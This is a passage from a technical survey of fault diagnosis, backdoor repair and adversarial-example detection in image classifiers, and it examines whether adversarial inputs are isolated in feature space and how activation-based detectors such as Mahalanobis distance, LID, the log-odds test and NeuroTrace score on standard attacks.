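Diagnosis can also mean describing the inputs. In *DNN-GP*, Wang, Hu and colleagues diagnose faults without looking inside the classifier. They train a separate network to describe images using a fixed list of recurring visual patterns, which they call concepts. For CIFAR-10, this network divides each image into an 8×8 grid and matches each position to the nearest of 512 concepts. They then compare which concepts appear in clean and attacked images, and how well the concepts fit. In their face images,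 perturbations that changed the predicted gender often resembled make-up.

This can help explain an attack, but it can't identify a defective kernel, because the description comes from a different network. Wang and colleagues also use it as a detector and report accuracy near 100% with a false-positive rate below 5%. They define that rate as the share of faulty images the detector mistakes for originals, which others would call missed attacks.

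### Faults in the training set-up

*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a program from the forum Stack Overflow that was meant to classify photographs of car crashes as minor, moderate or severe. Its accuracy was about 32%, no better than guessing. The accepted answer identified three mistakes: the wrong number of units in the last layer, an unsuitable activation function and the wrong loss function. Such faults are in lines of code, and the programmer has to correct them and train the network again. Ranking neurons would be of little use here because the wrong loss function affects how training adjusts every weight.

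Jahan and colleagues built a tool that diagnoses faults of this kind using measurements from the training run and a description of the network's structure. On 52 real faulty programs, it detected about 94% of the faults and identified the root cause of about 63%. The root-cause figure is more informative, because a tool that flagged every program as faulty would have detected all 52.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* compares several such tools on a benchmark of planted and real faults, including wrong learning rates, loss functions and activation functions. The researchers measured recall, the share of the known faults that a tool identifies. On the 22 faults in this comparison, the best specialised tool had an average recall of 0.31. GPT-4, a large language model now several generations old, reached 0.84 when given the program's code.

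The researchers then checked whether each fault had only one correct fix. Starting from the faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, retrained the network and looked for other combinations that performed at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real one. When these counted as correct, the best specialised tool's recall rose to 0.61 and GPT-4's to 0.91. So even when an experimenter knows which setting was wrong, a tool that flags a different one may have found a valid repair. For example, a network whose learning rate is too low may recover if it trains for longer.

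### When a repair needs a location

Localisation is most useful when a repair has to search through possible changes to the weights, because a CNN usually has far too many weights for an evolutionary search to handle easily. Sun and colleagues got their best results on one VGG-13 network by selecting 20 neurons. Selecting fewer left out some that had to be changed, and selecting more led to unnecessary changes. On VGG-16, their method took about 12 seconds to locate the neurons and 169 seconds to repair them. An older method, CARE, took more than 39,000 seconds, mostly on localisation, and barely reduced the backdoor's success rate.

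But a repair can also work without localisation. APRNN, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues tested, skips this step and calculates its changes by linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. On VGG-16 with the pixel-block trigger, it reduced the backdoor's success rate by 88.23% and accuracy by only 0.12%. The Shapley-guided repair reduced the success rate by 99.84%, but accuracy fell by 11.30%. The better choice depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. On ResNet-18, the Shapley-guided method was clearly better on average.

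For faults in the training set-up, localisation matters even less. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, a random search baseline, which tries random settings for a limited time, significantly improved 17 of 30 faulty models. Two advanced search methods improved 19 each, and AutoTrainer, which looks for symptoms during training and applies matching fixes, improved 10. GPT models improved 28 without being given the fault's location. In a preliminary test, pointing out the faulty settings to them hardly changed the results.

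The GPT models seem to have succeeded by proposing good settings for the task, whatever the fault. GPT-4's repairs averaged 81% accuracy for each of seven faults planted in a news classifier, compared with 82% for the original program. Across the planted faults, only about 18% of the changes in the known fixes appeared in the GPT models' successful repairs, so most of these repairs restored performance without undoing the change that caused the fault.

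## Are adversarial inputs isolated in feature space?

Feng and colleagues' second claim is that adversarial inputs are "isolated" in feature space, while normal ones are "successive". "Isolated" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Meaning | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated point | Almost every input right next to the adversarial one gets a different label | Labels of many very slightly changed copies |
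| Small region | The wrong label covers only a small pocket, cut off from the rest of its class | The pocket's extent in many directions, and a search for paths out of it |
| Instability | Noise changes an adversarial input's label more easily than a clean one's | Label changes for both kinds of input under the same noise |
| Separate cluster | Adversarial inputs lie apart from clean ones | Positions of many inputs of both kinds |

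One of these can be true without the others. Photographs from a faulty camera might form a separate cluster and still have stable labels. An adversarial input might be unstable because it lies near the edge of a region, even if that region is huge.

### Model Doctor's noise experiment

Feng and colleagues compared normal images with adversarial versions made with FGSM, a one-step attack. For each image, they added random noise ten times at arbitrary layers of the network, and averaged the results over 100 samples. Accuracy on the normal images stayed close to 100% for noise values up to 0.3. With some noise, nearly all the adversarial images returned to their true label, and fewer than 10% kept the false one.

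Feng and colleagues measured instability in this experiment and inferred isolation from it, but they did not measure the size of any region or the distance between adversarial and clean inputs. They also don't name the network, dataset or perturbation budget, or report a detection rate.

If both results hold at the same noise level, a rule that flags every image whose label changes would have caught over 90% of these adversarial images. Its false-positive rate in practice is harder to guess, because accuracy near 100% means that the network classified nearly all the normal images correctly to begin with. Ordinary images that it gets wrong, or only just gets right, might also change label and cause false positives.

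A noise value of 0.3 is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations. It would swamp a feature map with values around 0.1 but barely affect one with values around 10. In the last layer before average pooling and a linear classifier, most of the noise cancels. If each cell of an 8×8 map receives independent noise between −0.3 and 0.3, the map's average typically moves by about 0.02. With 64 such maps and weights of around 0.5, a logit typically moves by about 0.09.

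The most informative result is that 90% or more of the adversarial inputs lost their false label. If the boundary between two classes is flat and the noise is centred on zero, a noisy copy is as likely to move away from the boundary as towards it, so at least half of the copies should stay on the side where they started. For nearly all of them to return to the true class, the noise must push adversarial inputs in a consistent direction. If the noise was centred on zero, this can't happen in the final linear layer, so the effect must come from earlier layers.

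### Probing the pixels around an adversarial image

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images are isolated points in pixel space rather than feature space, so their results are only indirect evidence about Feng and colleagues' claim. They studied logistic regression (a linear model) and a small CNN on MNIST digits, and a large CNN, OverFeat, on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with an attack that searches for the smallest distortion that produces a chosen wrong label.

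They then added random noise to each adversarial image and to its original, and recorded the new labels. They made 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion.

The adversarial images left the adversarial region completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the distortion that had put them there, especially with OverFeat. Adversarial images are therefore not isolated points. The original images were still much more stable, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' result. The adversarial images also varied a lot, as some kept their label under strong noise and others lost it almost immediately.

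A network's logits change continuously with its input, so an adversarial input cannot be a strictly isolated point. Suppose the wrong class's logit leads all others by 2, and that lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance. Every input less than 0.2 away then gets the same wrong label. Tabacof and Valle found experimentally that the surrounding region is often large enough to matter.

But the strength of the noise exaggerates the depth of the region. An OverFeat input image has 146,523 values, and random noise spreads across all of them. Noise as long as the adversarial distortion typically moves the image only 1/383 of that length in any given direction (383 is the square root of 146,523). Under this noise, an image that had crossed a flat boundary by only a hundredth of the distortion's length would nearly always keep its wrong label.

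Tabacof and Valle's results also show the consistent push. When they added noise with the same variance as the distortion to 100 copies of an image, OverFeat almost always either kept the label for all the copies or changed it for all of them. Chance movements across a flat boundary would not change the label of every copy. Logistic regression, which has flat boundaries, kept the false label for more adversarial images under strong noise than the small CNN did on the same digits.

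### Are there small pockets?

With a pooled linear head, the region of the final feature space classified as "horse" is connected, so it has no isolated pockets. The "horse" logit's lead over any other logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. At any point on the line segment between two "horse" points, that lead is therefore a weighted average of the leads at the two ends. Both of those are positive, so the average is positive too, and every point on the segment is also classified as "horse".

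Every point on the straight line between an adversarial "horse" and any real "horse" is therefore classified as "horse", so no attack can create an isolated pocket in this space. In Feng and colleagues' terms, adversarial inputs are just as "successive" here as normal ones. However, some points on the line may not correspond to any possible image, so the proof doesn't rule out pockets among the images themselves.

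Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for such pockets in the pixel space of CaffeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They used 1,000 pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary image and an image of something else that an attack had pushed into the same class. They first tried a straight path between the two. If any point on it had a different label, they moved the midpoint to the nearest point in the shared class and repeated the procedure on both halves.

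They found an unbroken, nearly straight path for every pair. They could check only a finite number of points on each path, but the result is good evidence that these adversarial images were not in closed pockets.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the search from paths to surfaces. They joined four images of the same predicted class into a loop, then tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that the classifier also assigned to that class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of about half a brightness level per pixel. They point out that a network can be easy to attack even if its classes are not fragmented.

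This test would miss a small pocket, though. In three or more dimensions, a loop around a ball can slip off it, so a surface can fill the loop without touching the ball. Fawzi and colleagues' paths are more relevant because they start inside the supposed pocket.

Another way to judge the size of adversarial regions is to count the directions that lead to them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did this for 100 test images from CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then for the shortest such change at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the boundary was usually still close when they tried random mixtures of these directions. They conclude that this contradicts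 the view that adversarial inputs are isolated.

The measurement shows where wrong answers begin but not how far the wrong region extends. It also leaves out mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, and these could be up to 60% of the mixtures for a normally trained network. Even so, a wrong region that spans 50 directions is far too broad to be a thin spike.

The 50 directions are also few compared with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A random change typically has only about 13% of its length in the space those directions span. This helps explain how a clean image can have adversarial inputs close by in many directions and still be stable under random noise.

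### Why noise favours the original class

A curved boundary may be one source of the consistent push. Paiton and colleagues found that in normally trained networks, the boundary near a clean image tends to bend away from the image and around the adversarial input. Fawzi and colleagues report the same asymmetry, with average curvature that is negative near clean images and positive near slightly perturbed ones.

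Even a slight bend in the boundary can matter. Suppose the boundary near an adversarial input is shaped like the inside of a ball of radius ρ, and we add noise of length R. Most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, but because the boundary bends, this movement brings the input closer to it by about R²/(2ρ). The noise also moves the input directly towards or away from the boundary at random, typically by R/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The two effects are equal when ρ is about 28R, and the effect of the bend is larger when ρ is smaller than that.

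Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, approach the question through the final feature space. They start from a network whose last layer is linear. The difference between the logits of two classes, called the *log-odds*, is then:

log-odds of "horse" over "dog" = (weights for "horse" − weights for "dog") · features

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the products. Only movement along the difference between the two weight vectors changes the log-odds. The shortest attack in feature space therefore follows that direction.

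In the four-kernel network from earlier, subtracting the "dog" weights from the "horse" weights gives 0, −0.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Take a dog photograph with average activations of 1.5, 4, 0.2 and 0.1:

| | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 | Kernel 4 | Log-odds of "horse" over "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | |
| Original features | 1.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.3 |
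| Shortest change to reach the boundary | 0 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.29 | 0 |

Changing kernel 1 would not help an attacker because it has the same weight for both classes. The attacker can't set the features directly and has to find pixel changes that move them in the right direction. Roth and colleagues show that common gradient attacks do roughly this, because the gradient translates the difference between the two classes' weights into pixel changes.

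The adversarial pixel changes have to work together to move the features so far in one direction. Roth and colleagues conjecture that these changes are fragile because they are fitted to the details of one particular image. Noise disturbs those details and weakens the changes' combined effect, so the features move back along the same line towards the original class. A clean image has no coordinated changes to disrupt, so noise moves its features in no particular direction.

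Roth and colleagues' measurements on a seven-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 support this account but don't prove it. PGD attacks moved the features much further than random noise of similar length did, and in a direction much closer to the weight difference. Adding noise to the attacked images also moved their features more in line with a weight difference than adding noise to clean images did. In plots of the nearby pixel space, the adversarial images lay, on average, in a cone-shaped region surrounded by the original class.

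*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation for the instability of adversarial inputs, which is that they lie closer to a decision boundary than clean ones do. Roth and colleagues found the opposite, with an average distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for clean ones. Their attack continued past the boundary, which lay on average 43% of the way from the clean image to the adversarial one. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would leave its images much closer to the boundary, and the simpler explanation may be enough for those images.

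### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues turned the drift into a detector:

1. The network classifies the image, for example as "horse".
2. The test adds random noise to the image many times and measures the average change in the log-odds of every other class over "horse".
3. From each change, it subtracts the average change for clean images with the same pair of classes, then divides by the standard deviation.
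4. If any result exceeds the threshold for its pair of classes, the test flags the image. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most is the best guess at the original label.

Step 3 is necessary because some classes are easier to confuse than others. For example, adding noise to a clean image of a cat might make it look more like a dog but no more like a truck.

Suppose the attacked dog photograph has a "horse" logit 2.0 above its "dog" logit, and noise reduces this gap to 1.2, so the log-odds of "dog" against "horse" rise by 0.8. If they rise by 0.1 on average for clean horses, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardized rise is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the test flags the image and returns "dog" as the likely true class, even though the network still classifies it as "horse".

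The test can therefore work without the noise restoring the right label. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but never made it the most probable. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, noise returned nearly all the adversarial images to their true label. Feng and colleagues used a one-step attack and added noise inside the network, while Roth and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD and added noise to the pixels. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

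On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of PGD images for a large residual network with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. For two smaller CNNs, it detected 95.0% and 93.8%, with false-positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. For five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, it detected over 99% of PGD images with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

Detection was less reliable for weaker attacks, although these also fooled the network less often. The test worked on some attacks that limit the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. It caught 96.1% of images from one such version of PGD at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. At a false-positive rate of 4.8%, it caught 91.6% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

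Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, got similar results for a standard attack on another network, where the test detected over 96% of adversarial inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. However, the test failed against attacks designed to evade it.

### The strength of the noise

Whether adversarial inputs seem unstable can depend on how much noise is added. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added noise to clean and adversarial images and measured how far the features moved in CLIP models. These models were based on vision transformers, so the results may not carry over to CNNs.

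Under weak noise, the features of adversarial images moved slightly less than those of clean images, but under strong noise they moved much further. The same reversal appeared with different kinds of noise, with changes to colour and geometry, and at attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. A test with only weak noise could therefore make adversarial inputs look more stable than clean ones. *FPT-Noise* (2025), also about CLIP, describes a similar pattern.

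Strong noise also corrected many of the wrong answers. PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced average accuracy on eight datasets from 76.1% to almost zero. Adding random noise of up to 48/255 to each pixel value, twelve times the attack budget, raised accuracy to 60.5%. This result is closer to Feng and colleagues' than to Roth and colleagues'.

The difference between clean and adversarial inputs largely disappeared in two CLIP models that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Malik and colleagues suggest that this training removes the fragile regions where adversarial features would otherwise lie. This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattened the decision boundary in CNNs. With a flatter boundary, noise would push inputs towards their original class less consistently.

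### Do adversarial inputs form a cluster of their own?

In pixel space, adversarial images are clearly scattered among the clean ones rather than isolated from them. Roth and colleagues found that, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, an adversarial CIFAR-10 image was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the dataset.

Adversarial inputs could still be separate from clean ones in feature space, because an attack moves the features much further than random noise would. But an attack that makes the network classify a dog as a horse moves the dog's features towards those of real horses. To form a separate cluster, adversarial inputs would also have to differ from real horses in some way that doesn't affect the final layer's output.

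Malik and colleagues plotted how far and in which direction the attack moved each image's features, and the adversarial images formed a distinct group. Calculating these movements requires the clean original, which a detector doesn't have, so the plot doesn't show that the adversarial features themselves form a separate group. Their more relevant finding is that adversarial features were, on average, less similar to clean features than the features of noisy clean images were.

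*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) measured how similar each image's features were to the class averages at every layer of a ResNet-20. The best threshold on this similarity detected about 80% of adversarial inputs, so the measure only partly separates them from clean inputs.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, suggest that adversarial inputs may differ from clean ones more in spread than in location. They compared batches of images using the features just before the final layer. The variance clearly separated clean from adversarial batches, while the values of a common statistic that is mainly sensitive to shifts in the average overlapped considerably. Their test combines the variance with the features' response to noise. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it almost always detected adversarial batches of only ten images.

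Detecting a batch of adversarial images is much easier than detecting a single one. For example, a feature might be centred on zero for both kinds of input, with a standard deviation of 1 for clean images and 1.5 for adversarial ones. Scoring single images by their distance from zero gives an AUC of only 63%, while comparing the variances of batches of 50 gives an AUC over 99%. Adversarial inputs can therefore differ clearly from clean ones as a group even when the two groups overlap heavily in feature space.

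### Which meanings hold up

Adversarial inputs are not isolated points under any attack, because the network's logits are continuous. Small disconnected pockets are impossible in the final feature space of a pooled linear head, and Fawzi and colleagues found none in pixel space for the attack they tried. Such pockets could still exist in the intermediate layers, where nobody seems to have tested for them as directly.

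The evidence is strongest for instability under noise. It appeared in several CNNs, under moderate or strong noise, with FGSM, PGD and attacks that search for the smallest distortion. This instability is a property of attacks that aim only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the noise test can produce adversarial inputs that pass it, and adversarial training can largely remove the instability.

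The evidence that adversarial inputs form a separate cluster is weaker. Standard attacks leave statistical traces in the features, especially across a batch, but these traces don't place every adversarial input in a region separate from clean images. A detector can still use the traces if the overlap is small enough.

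## How do detectors use internal activations, and how well do they score on standard attacks?

Attacks leave traces in a network's internal activations, and some detectors use these traces to compute a suspicion score. Several designs from 2018 compare an image's features with those of ordinary images. Newer ones also record which channels are active and how the network connects them. Many of these detectors catch over 90% of standard attacks with few false positives, but a detector that uses only pixels does about as well.

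### Distance from the class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features lie from the nearest class. They first average the features of each class's training images, which gives a mean μ_c for every class c. They then compute a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, its squared Mahalanobis distance from class c is:

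d² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The suspicion score is the smallest d² over all classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little.

Suppose a layer has only two features. Each has a variance of 1 within a class, and their correlation is 0.8. For an image that differs from the class mean by u in the first feature and v in the second, the formula becomes:

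d² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36

If the mean for "horse" is (5, 4) and the mean for "dog" is (1, 3), two photographs might score as follows:

| | Features | d² from "horse" | d² from "dog" | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | (6, 5) | 0.4 / 0.36 = 1.1 | 13 / 0.36 = 36.1 | 1.1 |
| Photo B | (6, 3) | 3.6 / 0.36 = 10 | 25 / 0.36 = 69.4 | 10 |

Both photographs are about 1.4 from the "horse" mean in straight-line distance. But in clean photographs of horses the two features tend to rise and fall together, while in photo B one is high and the other is low. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this correlation. If the features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 57% of clean horse photographs are at least as far from the mean as photo A by this measure, and only 0.7% are at least as far as photo B.

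This helps detect attacks because a network can label an attacked image of a dog "horse" even though the image activates a combination of features that images of real horses almost never activate.

Lee and colleagues justify modelling each class's features as a Gaussian by showing that, if all the Gaussians had the same covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can also work with features that aren't Gaussian. They also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the network itself, which is good evidence that the classes are well separated. However, a detector depends on how often clean images fall far from their class mean, and such images are too rare to affect accuracy much.

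The full method averages each feature map into one number, calculates a score at each of several layers, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. It learns the weights from examples of clean and abnormal images. *Igeood* (2022) points out that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, so the method uses a pseudo-inverse instead. The pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training features never vary, so the score would miss an attack that moved the features only in those directions.

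Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues also change its pixels slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal, much like FGSM in reverse. They tested the detector on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as foreign images. With 5% of clean images wrongly rejected, it detected 54.5% of the foreign images using the final layer alone, 91.5% using all layers, and 96.4% using all layers and the pixel change.

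In the main test on adversarial inputs, the method detected 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Local intrinsic dimensionality, the best earlier measure, detected 82.9%. Layer weights learned from FGSM images also worked for more complex attacks.

### How quickly neighbours accumulate

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance. Doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by 2², and doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2³. The exponent is the dimension, so the growth in the number of neighbours indicates the dimension of the region around a point.

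Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, expected this number to be higher for adversarial inputs. Clean images lie near surfaces with relatively few dimensions, while an attack can change every coordinate and so push an image off its surface. Its neighbours may then come from several surfaces at once. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, from nearest to farthest, the estimate is:

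LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k))

For example, if an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.59 and the LID is 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4, the average is −0.13 and the LID is 7.6. The second image has a higher LID because its neighbours are all at similar distances, with none much closer than the rest.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish a normal point from an adversarial one when simpler measures cannot. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the two points have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to their nearest neighbours and the same estimated density, but the normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point has an LID of 4.36.

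To save time, they look for neighbours in a random batch of training images instead of the whole collection. Batches of 100 images with 20 neighbours were enough. They calculate the LID at every layer and train a classifier on these values. The training set includes clean images, adversarial images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack. They label the noisy images as harmless, so the classifier can't succeed just by detecting changed pixels.

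Adversarial inputs had significantly higher LID than clean ones, especially in deep layers, but Ma and colleagues used five attacks with default settings and didn't search for stronger versions. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested adversarial images made on a different network from the target network. Such images can still fool the target network, but LID was ineffective at identifying them.

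### Labels that change between layers

An adversarial image of a dog still looks like a dog, so its features should resemble those of other dogs in early layers, but by the last layer they must resemble those of the wrong class. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, look for this change in the later layers.

At each layer, they reduce the activations to 100 numbers, find the five nearest clean images and take the most common label among them. An image therefore gets a sequence of labels, one per layer. From clean images they estimate the probability P_i that the label changes on reaching layer i. The score adds one term for each layer:

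log-likelihood = Σ [ln P_i if the label changes, ln(1 − P_i) if it doesn't]

Suppose there are four layers, and the probabilities that the label changes from one layer to the next are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. A clean image of a horse with the labels dog, horse, horse, horse has a log-likelihood of ln 0.3 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.98 = −1.3. An attacked image of a dog with the labels dog, dog, dog, horse has a log-likelihood of ln 0.7 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.02 = −4.4. Each sequence has one change, but the second is about 21 times less likely because its change comes at the last layer, where changes are rare.

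Katzir and Elovici tested this on a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, using the Carlini–Wagner attack with a random wrong class as the target for each image. The AUC was 92%. Clean images that the network misclassified made up 6.3% of all clean images but 30 to 40% of the false positives, and their labels also tended to change in late layers. Excluding these images raised the AUC to 95%.

A late change of label is therefore a sign of error as well as of attack. This somewhat lowers the accuracy of a detector meant to flag only altered images, but the false positives are useful warnings for someone who wants to know when to distrust the network.

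### Turning active channels into a graph

*Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann, 2022) traces the last convolutional layer's activations back to the pixels to find where in the image the network is responding, then measures how disordered the resulting map is in 3×3-pixel patches. The maps were broader for attacked images than for clean ones. In a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet, the average disorder alone was enough to detect 92 to 95% of images from five attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

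NeuroTrace, published in April 2026, uses the activations of the whole network. It builds on the graphs from DeepProv, the repair method described earlier. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, convert each image's path through the network into a graph and classify the graph:

1. They run the image through the network and record the activations of each channel. In fully connected layers, they record each unit separately.
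2. Every channel whose activation reaches a threshold becomes a node. The node stores the average of the channel's feature map, its overall size and a measure of how many of its cells are inactive.
3. An edge connects two nodes if the first channel feeds into the second. The edge's value comes from the network's learned weights, with all the weights between two channels combined into one number.
4. A graph neural network processes the nodes in three rounds. In each round, every node combines its own numbers with the average of its neighbours' numbers. The network then averages all the nodes and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

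The test network was a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 with about 95% accuracy. For each attack, the detector was trained on 800 clean and 800 adversarial images and tested on another 200 of each. The first three attacks in the table use the network's gradients, and the other three work without access to its internals.

| Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | False positives when detecting 95% |
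|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.45% | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| PGD | 99.56% | 90.5% | 2.0% |
| APGD-DLR | 99.68% | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Square | 99.85% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| SPSA | 99.88% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| SIA | 99.98% | 99.0% | 0% |

A single detector trained on a mixture of all six attacks did even better, with at least 99.75% accuracy on each. Ben Hmida and Khan point out that this doesn't show how the detector would handle a new attack, because it was trained on all six.

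To see whether a detector works on attacks it wasn't trained on, the researchers trained one on the three gradient attacks and tested it on the other three, then did the reverse. Accuracy was 96.67% for PGD, 98.33% for Square, SPSA and SIA, and 100% for FGSM and AutoAttack. They consider these results their strongest evidence that different attacks disturb the network in similar ways.

It is less clear whether the detector needs the graph. The network's weights are the same for every image, so the edges differ between images only because different channels pass the threshold. The graphs averaged 2,330 nodes for each of FGSM, PGD and Square, and the average number of edges differed by less than 0.2%. These averages suggest that the graph's shape changes little and that most of the information is in how strongly the channels respond, although they could hide differences between individual images.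 A simpler classifier that used only the channel activations might do as well. Ben Hmida and Khan leave separate tests of the node values, edges and graph structure to future work.

### What NeuroTrace's scores rest on

The attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 brightness levels instead of the usual 8. Ben Hmida and Khan describe this larger limit as a stress test. It makes the attacks more likely to fool the classifier, but also easier to detect. In a patch of clear sky, FGSM can raise one pixel by 0.3 and lower the next by 0.3, so two pixels that were almost identical then differ by more than half the full brightness range. A rule that measured the contrast between neighbouring pixels could detect this without using the network.

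A high score at this budget therefore says little about performance at 8/255, let alone at smaller budgets.

The false-positive rates also depend on very few images. If we set the threshold so that two of the 200 clean test images (1%) score above it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. By comparison, four of the five attack tests in Amirian and colleagues' work used around 50,000 images each, where 1% is about 500 images.

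The transfer tests were apparently even smaller. All their detection rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 clean and 30 adversarial images per test. The detector's accuracy of 98.33% on Square would then mean one mistake in 60 images. A test with 30 clean images can't measure a false-positive rate of 1%, since one false positive is already 3.3%. A detector with no false positives in such a test could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

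The paper gives two very different sets of figures for the time and storage needed to build a graph. One passage estimates 15 to 25 milliseconds and 0.5 to 2 megabytes per CIFAR-10 image, but the measurements reported later are 16 to 21 seconds and 5.3 megabytes. At the measured rates, 10,000 images would require at least 44 hours and 53 gigabytes. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend the current version for audits and investigations after an incident, where a delay is acceptable. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

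### Changing the weights and watching the loss

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the trained weights and record how the loss on each image responds, without reading the network's activations. A clean photograph of an aeroplane might depend on the same wing-detecting kernels as other aeroplanes, so a change that damages those kernels should raise the loss on all of them together. If an adversarial image gets the label "aeroplane" in some other way, its loss should rise and fall under different weight changes.

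The method needs a set of trusted images that the network is known to process normally. It treats the network's own answer as the correct label for each test image, so nobody has to label the test images. In its simplest form, the score is:

normality of image x = average over trusted images z of correlation(loss on x, loss on z)

The correlation runs over the altered copies of the network, of which there were about 2,000. A low value is suspicious.

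For their test on adversarial inputs, Keenan and colleagues used a more powerful version that also compares the test images with one another. It places all the images on a map, with images close together if their losses respond in similar ways, and measures each test image's distance from its ten nearest trusted images. The AUCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
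| PGD | 98.2% |
| AutoAttack | 97.2% |
| Square | 88.8% |
| FGSM | 88.0% |

These scores are lower than NeuroTrace's, especially for Square and FGSM, but the detector had not trained on any adversarial images. It did, however, need all the test images at once, so a system that has to judge each image as it arrives can't use this version. If many of the test images come from the same attack, they may form a group that is easier to recognise than a single attacked image.

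Processing took about 120 milliseconds per image on one H100 GPU. Using 250 altered copies instead of 2,000 would cut this to about 15 milliseconds, with little loss of accuracy in a test on backdoors.

Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly to detect backdoors and describe the results on adversarial inputs as preliminary. In one experiment, they mapped clean images, images with a backdoor trigger, images from another dataset and PGD images with a budget of 8/255. The images grouped mainly by class, but within each class the clean and PGD images formed distinct subgroups. This is better evidence of separation than the plots in the previous section, because it doesn't require the clean original of each attacked image. But the images separate by how the loss responds to weight changes, so the result doesn't show that adversarial inputs form their own cluster in feature space.

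### Moving a detector to another network

A detector trained on a classifier's activations may stop working if the classifier is replaced. Even if both networks solve the same task, channel 17 might respond to fur in the old one and to wheels in the new one.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to save part of the old detector. Its graph has only four nodes, one for each of four stages in the network. For each stage, the method averages the feature maps and converts the averages into a list of 128 numbers. The strength of each edge depends on how similar the lists for its two nodes are, so it changes with the image, unlike NeuroTrace's edge values. A graph network then produces the suspicion score.

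Moving the detector to a replacement classifier requires training new conversion layers while keeping the graph network fixed. The old classifier also runs on the same image, and its four lists are used to make small corrections to the replacement's lists, so both classifiers have to process every image even after the move.

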